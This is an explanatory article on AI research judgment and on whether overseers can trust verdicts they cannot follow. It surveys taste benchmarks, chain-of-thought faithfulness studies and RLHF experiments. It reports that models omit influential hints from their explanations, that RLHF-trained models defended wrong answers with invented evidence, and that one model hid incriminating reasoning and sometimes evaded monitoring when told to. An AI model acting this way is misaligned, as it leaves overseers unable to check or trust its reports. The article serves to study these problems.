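# Illegible AI research judgment: whether humans should trust conclusions they cannot follow

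## What is a research verdict without reasons, and who has to rely on one?

Research judgment, which researchers also call taste, is the ability to tell which problems, experiments and arguments are worth pursuing or believing. Researchers acquire it over years of practice, and many cannot explain how they make their judgments. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also choose experiments, rank ideas and assess arguments, including arguments about whether other AI systems are safe. Sometimes the people in charge cannot follow how a system reached its conclusion and must decide whether to act on it anyway.

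Suppose a team is testing a method for detecting deception in small AI models. Halfway through, the team's AI assistant recommends stopping the experiment and running a different one. When the team asks why, the assistant gives a few sentences about the current approach looking unpromising, which would fit almost any experiment. The team can try the recommendation and have a result within days. If the team has computing power to spare, it can let both experiments finish and compare them.

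Suppose a company has assembled several hundred pages of evidence that its next model is safe to release. An AI system reviews them and concludes that the argument does not hold, but does not identify a step that the company's researchers can recognise as wrong. No upcoming result will settle whether the AI is right. If the company holds the model back, nobody finds out how it would have behaved. Releasing it would test the conclusion only by running the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out, and even months of good behaviour would not show what the model will do in a situation that has not yet come up.

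### Terms

Both conclusions are verdicts, meaning conclusions delivered by a judge, human or AI. The overseer is the person or team who must decide whether to act on a verdict. The overseer defers by acting on a verdict because the judge gave it, without having checked the grounds for it. A team that reruns the analysis, comes to agree and then stops the experiment has not deferred. The overseer overrides a verdict by acting against it, based on their own view. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of both judge and overseer. A judge's track record is its past verdicts and how they turned out.

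A judgment is illegible when nobody can put its real grounds into a form that the overseer can follow. A fluent justification does not make a verdict legible if it leaves out the grounds that actually produced the verdict. Legibility also depends on the overseer, since a specialist may be able to follow reasoning that a head of department cannot.

Research tasks differ in how easily anyone can tell success from failure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the researcher Jan Leike in placing them on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, has no such test, and competent experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy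 tasks easily. They recognise a picture of a bus at a glance, for example, though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

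Physics could recover from that mistake because physicists could run more experiments with little danger to anyone. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, often lacks this safety margin. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error. The choice between two experiments is less worrying because a result follows within days. Even so, they list steering a whole body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks. A year of such choices is much harder to grade than a single one, because nobody sees the research that the team would otherwise have done.

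### Four cases that look alike

People complain that a judgment comes "without reasons" in several quite different situations, and the remedy differs with the situation.

Often the knowledge could be stated, but nobody has written it down. A technician knows that one measurement script has given wrong numbers since the last update but has never documented it. An AI system that has processed every log of a project may have picked up hundreds of facts like this. If the recommendation to stop the experiment rests on one of them, the overseer can get the reason by asking a better question.

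Other knowledge is hard or impossible to put into words. The standard account comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell how they keep their balance. He explained that a skilled person attends to one thing while relying on awareness of many others, as a cyclist watches the road while relying on small sensations of tilt and pressure. People can tell what they attend to, he argued, but are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of what they only rely on. Examining a detail more closely does not help much, because its meaning comes from its bearing on the whole, and a person who attends only to the detail loses that meaning. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell" and extended it to science, where he took tacit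 knowledge to be a crucial part of what scientists know.

Research taste seems to fit this description well. It is less clear whether an AI system's judgment does, since Polanyi was describing the attention of a conscious person. An AI system can show the same outward pattern, performing reliably without being able to state a rule for what it does. An overseer who sees this pattern should not assume that the rest of Polanyi's account applies.

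A verdict may also have complete reasons that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for very capable AI may rest on such reasons, and that safety assessments written by AI will drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to human readers. An argument can be hard to follow because it is long or because its concepts are unfamiliar. A team of fifty readers can divide up a ten-thousand-page argument, though someone must still judge how the parts fit together. If the argument uses a concept that none of them knows, somebody has to learn it before the team can assess the argument.

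Finally, a system's mechanism may be opaque while its stated argument is open to inspection. Nobody can read a large neural network's reasoning from the billions of numbers that make it up. But if the network outputs a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check it line by line, and whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on how the network found it. Similarly, if the system had supported its safety verdict with the claim that some of the company's test questions had leaked into the model's training data, the researchers could have checked that claim. People who complain that AI is a "black box" often fail to separate this case from the others, which makes the problem seem larger than it is.

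A verdict can stay illegible after the overseer has asked for reasons, either because it depends on skill that nobody can put into words or because the overseer cannot follow the reasons given. Both can be true of a single verdict. A review of a safety case might cite a thousand experiments that share assumptions and methods, which is too much for one reader to follow, and its conclusion might also depend on a sense, which nobody can put into words, of how much those shared assumptions weaken the combined evidence.

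### Why the question is practical now

AI systems already do much of the work that produces such verdicts. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed public measures of AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how the company divides its computing power. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is to some extent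 an AI verdict itself.

Anthropic also measures the kind of choice in the first example. Its internal test asks Claude to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

There are too many agents for people to review every choice they make. KSL reported that about 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it screened that month. This screening guards against forbidden actions, but it can miss a badly chosen experiment because every action in the experiment may be permitted.

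The people who oversee alignment work are the most exposed to verdicts without reasons, because the laboratories plan to automate that work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety research to AI once AI can improve itself. Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes for a model that matches human alignment researchers and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". Taken at face value, this is a plan to defer to the model's judgment. When Transformer's reporter asked alignment researchers whether they had a benchmark or checklist for deciding that a system was ready for such work, they said no. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in the later stages of automation to that of a funding body, which assesses the results of its grants and decides what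 to fund next.

People outside an AI company may also have to rely on verdicts without seeing the reasons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's judgment is not illegible in the sense used here, because its staff know their reasons and could state them. Still, members of the public who read the assessment have to decide how far to trust METR, much like the team with the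 unexplained recommendation.

People can usually still follow the research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of Claude devised ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, and Anthropic's researchers could still interpret what the copies had done and why. They warned that the models' ideas could become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people would struggle to catch, and that the outcome could be an "alien science". The experiment supports this forecast only indirectly, because the researchers deliberately chose a well-defined problem with a single score, and most alignment problems have no such score. Anthropic also suggested that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste in the models. The bottleneck would then move from producing ideas to evaluating them, which would put more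 of the burden on whoever has to judge the results.

### Christiano's "Inaccessible information"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the underlying problem in *Inaccessible Information* (2020), before any of these systems existed. He asked what people can get out of a model that has learned more than they can check. He counted information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable information would supply it as a by-product. For instance, a model trained to predict the next day's events might also turn out to predict the next month's. Everything else is inaccessible. "What will Alice say?" is accessible, because one can wait and listen, while "What is Alice thinking?" is not. In another of his pairs, which is very close to the safety example, people can find out whether an argument is convincing but may have no way to find out whether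 it is correct.

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of the field, summarised the difficulty as a mismatch between the accessible information people know how to train models on and the inaccessible information they want models to use. Christiano gave what he described as an informal argument for why training does not simply close this gap. His example is a model that predicts Alice's words well, partly because it has built up a detailed representation of her thoughts. Its developers train it to answer questions about those thoughts, and reward every answer that passes the checks they can devise. One model that would earn the reward translates its representation into plain language. Another predicts which answer the developers will find most believable and gives that, which Christiano called the instrumental policy. This policy may be simpler to produce by training, since it reuses the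 model's predictive machinery and needs no translator. Where the developers cannot check the answers, they cannot tell from the rewards which model they have. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a way around the argument.

His distinction is separate from the one between legible and illegible judgments. A question is accessible if anyone can find out the answer, and a judgment is legible if the overseer can follow the reasons for it. The recommendation to switch experiments is illegible, but its subject matter is largely accessible, so a team could collect a hundred such recommendations and count how many turned out well. The verdict on the safety argument is illegible and mostly about something inaccessible, so the overseer has neither the reasoning nor a safe way to check the verdict.

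### The dilemma

An overseer who acted only on reasons that people can follow would reject some correct verdicts. Christiano imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would make no research progress, because such tests miss much of what matters in a business. A laboratory that discarded every unexplained verdict would likewise keep paying for experiments that a better judge would have stopped, and it might release a model that its own AI reviewer had correctly judged unsafe.

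The opposite rule is to act on whatever the system concludes. This uses all the system's skill, but it makes the human check a formality, because the overseer's approval no longer depends on anything the overseer knows. If the system is wrong, or has learned in training to produce verdicts that please people, nobody in the process would be able to tell.

How much this matters depends on what the verdict is used to decide. Obeying a mistaken recommendation to switch experiments wastes some days of computing, while obeying a mistaken verdict that a safety argument fails delays a product, perhaps at great expense. But when the same system reviews the next model, it may conclude that the argument holds and give equally little explanation. An overseer used to obeying it would then release the model.

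## How good is the research judgment of current AI systems?

How good AI research judgment appears depends on what it is compared with. On small machine-learning problems where a computer can score each attempt, the best AI system now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. When asked to pick the better of two safety research proposals, most systems agree with experienced researchers about as often as a coin toss would. Other studies compare AI judgment with what scientists went on to publish or cite, with mixed results.

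### Judgment scored by outcomes

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave every participant the same research problems, so it measures how well someone designs and interprets experiments, but not how well they choose problems.

A model that writes excellent code can get good results from mediocre ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided the work between two agents to test research judgment separately from coding skill. The Researcher, the model being tested, studies the problem and the data and describes an experiment in words, but cannot run it. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a graphics processing unit, or GPU, used to train AI models) and reports the result. The Researcher uses the report to propose the next experiment. An attempt ends after the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher's thinking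 does not count towards the 40 hours, so it benefits from working out in advance which experiments are worth running.

The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers beforehand. During an attempt, the Researcher sees how its solutions score on one dataset, but its final score comes from another that it never sees.

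For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role with the same limits and the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each received paid time to read up on the field first, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its standard.

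Jaffe and Sherburn compare the expert and the model using a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so they use the lower of the two final scores. If the expert uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times, and they combine the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

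A direct comparison with experts doesn't count anything a model achieves beyond the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the earlier Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result using Opus 5.0's multiplier against the experts.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed a little under half the experts' computing time, and an average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human attempt including salary. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could have given quite a different figure. Claude Fable 5.1 refused one task and had a multiplier of 1.68 on the other seven. Its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier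 of 0.03.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months, without a similar acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result.

TasteVal tests something close to what a team faces when its AI assistant recommends stopping one experiment and starting another. But Jaffe and Sherburn caution that they deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring a solution usually takes under ten minutes and involves little noise, whereas researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. To test how much this matters, they hid the scores and the scoring method from the Researcher on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and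 the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the human experts could see the scores.

The records of the attempts also show a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest human experts first measured how much a result varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A model that rarely does this could recommend changing direction because of a difference that is only noise.

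Good judgment also includes knowing roughly how an experiment will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same attempt. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between guessing that the score would equal the previous one and the limit set by random variation.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can choose among their own ideas. Six models received seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. Before any experiment ran, the models named a measurable result for each one, gave the probability that it would occur and ranked the five. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, which a research team would normally skip.

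Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two separate AI judges searched the literature to check whether it was new. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three standards. The models were worse at picking the best experiments. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but the experiment they had written down first was the favourite about as often. Their first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to meet all three standards.

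In Kanke's experiment, agents that had searched the literature and read the code behind each paper forecast the results about as accurately as a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals. This gives an overseer less reason to trust an agent's unexplained verdict just because it has read far more than it can report. The fresh copy may have done as well partly because the proposals had to be detailed enough for another system to carry out, so they already contained much of what the agents had learned. AI models produced all the quality ratings, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison.

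The auditors may also have shared the agents' preferences, since two of the three were among the models that had proposed the experiments. Kanke found that models from the same company produced more similar rankings than models from different companies. Several related models may therefore endorse an AI system's recommendation because they share a preference.

### Judgment scored by expert agreement

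Much safety research has no score to optimise, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety projects in response to 45 questions, one of which was what research would help when defences do well in tests but fail against real attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who graded it separately and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades.

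At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues went through the discussions to find out why. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More substantial disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work (23%), and from differences over how to weigh a project's importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

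Agreement across all the revised grades was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only those preferences, required a gap of at least two points between the two grades, and allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had graded both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines grades from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other person had graded both, agreement was 83%.

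The test therefore contains only the choices that someone found clear. Even so, the best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on only 60% of the pairs, and the lowest score was 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score ten points above or below 50%. Only Fable scored above that range, and only narrowly. With 19 models, one may score this high by luck. But Fable's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it rose by a similar amount when the model graded proposals one at a time, which suggests that at least some of the result is real.

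Models that do well on other benchmarks do not reliably do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents when Baig and colleagues ran TASTE, yet both scored near chance.

### Judgment scored by what researchers did next

Published research can be used to assess the research judgment of AI systems without a panel of experts. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. It then compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026.

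They summarised each paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. They then measured what share of the human papers' parts also appeared in similar AI proposals, giving more weight to rarer matches. Because human researchers also differ in their ideas, they used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The AI proposals reached only 18% of that level on ideas and about 26% on the literature they cited. The proposals matched the human papers' problems far more often than their approaches.

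Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that no human paper resembled received the worst ratings, which suggests that they were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that everyone else had missed. The models tested include inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

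Citations are another measure of the field's reaction, since they show which papers other researchers went on to use. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers had more citations. It assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. The models read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked a paper, and were rewarded for each correct answer. Training raised the accuracy of one mid-sized model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. On papers from 2025, newer than any in the training data, the trained model scored 83.1%.

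A model can therefore learn from the field's past reactions which papers will attract attention, but an overseer needs more than that. A paper may collect citations because its topic is fashionable. Authors also usually write an abstract after they know how the research turned out, so a team deciding whether to start an experiment has no such abstract. A year earlier, in *TastyBench*, Parv Mahajan and colleagues had asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. They were confident that the models' taste was not superhuman, but they thought it risky to conclude that it was clearly worse than people's.

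### What disagreement with experts means

A model could match the experts on 60% of the pairs in TASTE either because it has poor judgment or because it has good judgment and disagrees with the experts where they are wrong.

The same rate of agreement with experts can imply very different model accuracy, depending on how often the experts are right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that the experts' answer is correct with probability *p* and the model's with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Agreement of 60% then means that the model is right about 64% of the time if the experts are right 87% of the time, but every time if the experts are right only 60% of the time.

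The agreement among the experts does not settle which case applies. Two judges who are each right about 87% of the time will agree 77% of the time if their mistakes are independent. But the ten researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they probably share many assumptions about which techniques work. Shared assumptions lead to correlated errors, or mistakes with a common cause, which make judges agree more often without making them more accurate. For example, a panel of physicists in 1880 would have agreed that the luminiferous aether deserved further study, and would have given a low mark to anyone who disagreed.

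Experts can also misjudge ideas that nobody has tried yet. Kanke describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. In the second, researchers carried out the ideas, and the AI ideas lost their advantage. The experts had overrated the models' ideas, which shows that errors in expert ratings can favor AI. The researchers in TASTE also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

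Some of the models' errors would be errors even if the experts were wrong about the proposals. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points, though the order has no bearing on which proposal is better. The models most sensitive to order also tended to score lower. A model that behaves like this is probably not seeing something the experts have missed.

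Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. The problem was worst on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on those pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of these 18. Guessing would have matched about half, so the low figure suggests a consistent preference that the researchers did not share, and in this case Baig and colleagues could trace it to a mistake.

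These faults explain only part of the disagreement, and comparing results across tests does not show who is right about the rest. Claude Opus 5.0 roughly matched the human experts on the four TasteVal tasks but scored near chance on TASTE. Someone who trusts the model could explain this gap by arguing that the experts' preferences are a poor standard. But the model may instead be better at one kind of task than the other. TasteVal lets a model learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while TASTE gives it one look at two documents. Choosing between safety proposals may also require predictions about future AI systems, for which small experiments offer little practice.

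The most direct way to find out would be to carry out both proposals whenever the model and the experts disagree. Baig and colleagues based the AI proposals on human ones that were each meant to occupy one or two researchers for four months. If the AI proposals are of similar size, carrying out all 50 in the test would take about 17 to 33 years of researchers' time. People would still have to judge which results mattered more for safety, and they might disagree about that too.

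## Why can the system not simply give its reasons?

Asking a model why it preferred one of two research proposals takes seconds, whereas carrying out both to see which was better can take years. A language model will nearly always give reasons, and they usually read well. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with the verdict, and they may convince an overseer to accept a wrong one. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it states what produced the verdict.

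### How people explain their own judgments

People, too, are sometimes unable to report what changed their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which this happened. In one, participants who feared snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound never sped up for the snakes. Afterwards these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sounds were just noise, but the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were. In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and then moved towards the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

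Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by choosing a cause that seems plausible, rather than by looking inward and finding the real one. On their account, the explanation is accurate when the real cause was noticeable and is something people expect to matter, and inaccurate otherwise. These two experiments support only part of the proposal, because people can fail to notice a change in themselves without making up a reason for it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article "mixed", because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, yet no research programme was continuing its work. If the proposal is even partly right, a senior researcher who explains why a project looks weak may give the standard objection to projects of that kind,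 even if something else prompted the doubt.

### A model that adds one way and explains another

Researchers can sometimes look inside a language model and compare its explanation with what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for internal features that correspond to concepts, traced how these features affect one another, and tested suspected steps by altering them. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento.

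Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a model adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model gives the explanation a person would find most plausible, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected a person to do.

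When the researchers gave Claude a calculation it could not easily do and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led there. But their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and it took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. It would not help anyone check why a model rejected several hundred pages of safety evidence.

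### Do models mention what influenced them?

A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata. If a hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

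Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate. When the hint was the user's opinion, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time. This should worry an overseer whose opinion appears in the project's notes, because a model could lean towards that opinion and then give other reasons for agreeing.

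Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers also tend to be shorter and so leave more out. Either way, an overseer who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

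Chains of thought can also be unfaithful in ways that hints do not reveal. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that a model may need to write text to reach its answer even though the words do not reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model may also hide information in its choice of words. If it does, paraphrasing the text should make its answers worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of such tests.

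Earlier studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to solve the problem, but that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model usually needs the text for a long calculation but may not need it to prefer one experiment to another, which is the kind of judgment that people also find hardest to explain. On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often when it reasoned for longer, so the text probably helped. But useful text can still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models solving school mathematics often reached correct answers through invalid steps, and did so more on harder problems.

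### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some chains of thought are no longer in ordinary English. Bronson Schoen, who studies models' reasoning at the safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common during training. According to Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. In one case the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared without explanation in the middle of a mathematics problem. Schoen thinks models develop a shorthand, as people do in notes to themselves, because nothing pushes this text towards standard English.

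Davies and Bearman propose that companies score readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. These interpretations help, but the reader then has to trust them as well.

Models may also come to write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this technique lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that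 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

Monitoring for misbehaviour is easier than following a research judgment. A monitor may need only one sentence about cheating on a test to raise an alarm. An overseer who wants to know why a model rated a safety argument as weak needs most of the reasoning, including how much weight the model gave to each part.

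### Testing explanations by prediction

An explanation can be partly faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far a model's explanations help others to predict its behaviour. For example, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two details. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

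score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so they score 30%. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

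Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. These decisions were all between two options and based on a few listed facts, so the scores may not apply to research verdicts, which depend on far more.

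In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by changing the prompt. The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had probably misled it. They then trained models to predict how such changes would affect their own answers, and the models' predictions also improved on new kinds of prompts. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt changes no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than from the conversation alone.

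Researchers disagree about what successful self-reports show. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself can describe its own behaviour better than its training examples did, because its explanations follow changes in behaviour that the examples do not cover. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes a related claim, that introspection is why models explain their own internal activity better than other models can. It attributes this advantage to a model already working in its own internal format. In practice, an overseer needs the reports to be accurate and does not have to settle this dispute.

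A research team can run a simple version of Karvonen's experiment. Suppose an AI assistant recommends stopping an experiment and says the reason is that the results have levelled off. The team can give a fresh copy of the assistant an altered log in which the results are still improving. If the copy also recommends stopping, the levelling off was probably not the deciding reason. The test is less informative when a recommendation is based on many overlapping reasons, since removing one may not change the recommendation even if that reason contributed to it.

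### Reasons that persuade

A system's reasons can mislead even an overseer who only wants to know whether a verdict is right, not what caused it. This is partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then favours outputs that the second model rates highly. This rewards a model for being right only to the extent that the raters can tell. Christiano's worry about a model that gives whatever answer its developers find most believable applies directly.

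*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes.

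Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' correctness. In one version of the experiment, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers about a passage rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and they misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing. Acceptance of faulty programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Its programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

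The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. In the programming task, the reward also only imitated human approval, because a program earned it by passing two simple tests. A specialist with a week to check the work would catch more errors. But the experts who graded the TASTE proposals were also short of time, and there was no answer key to reveal their mistakes.

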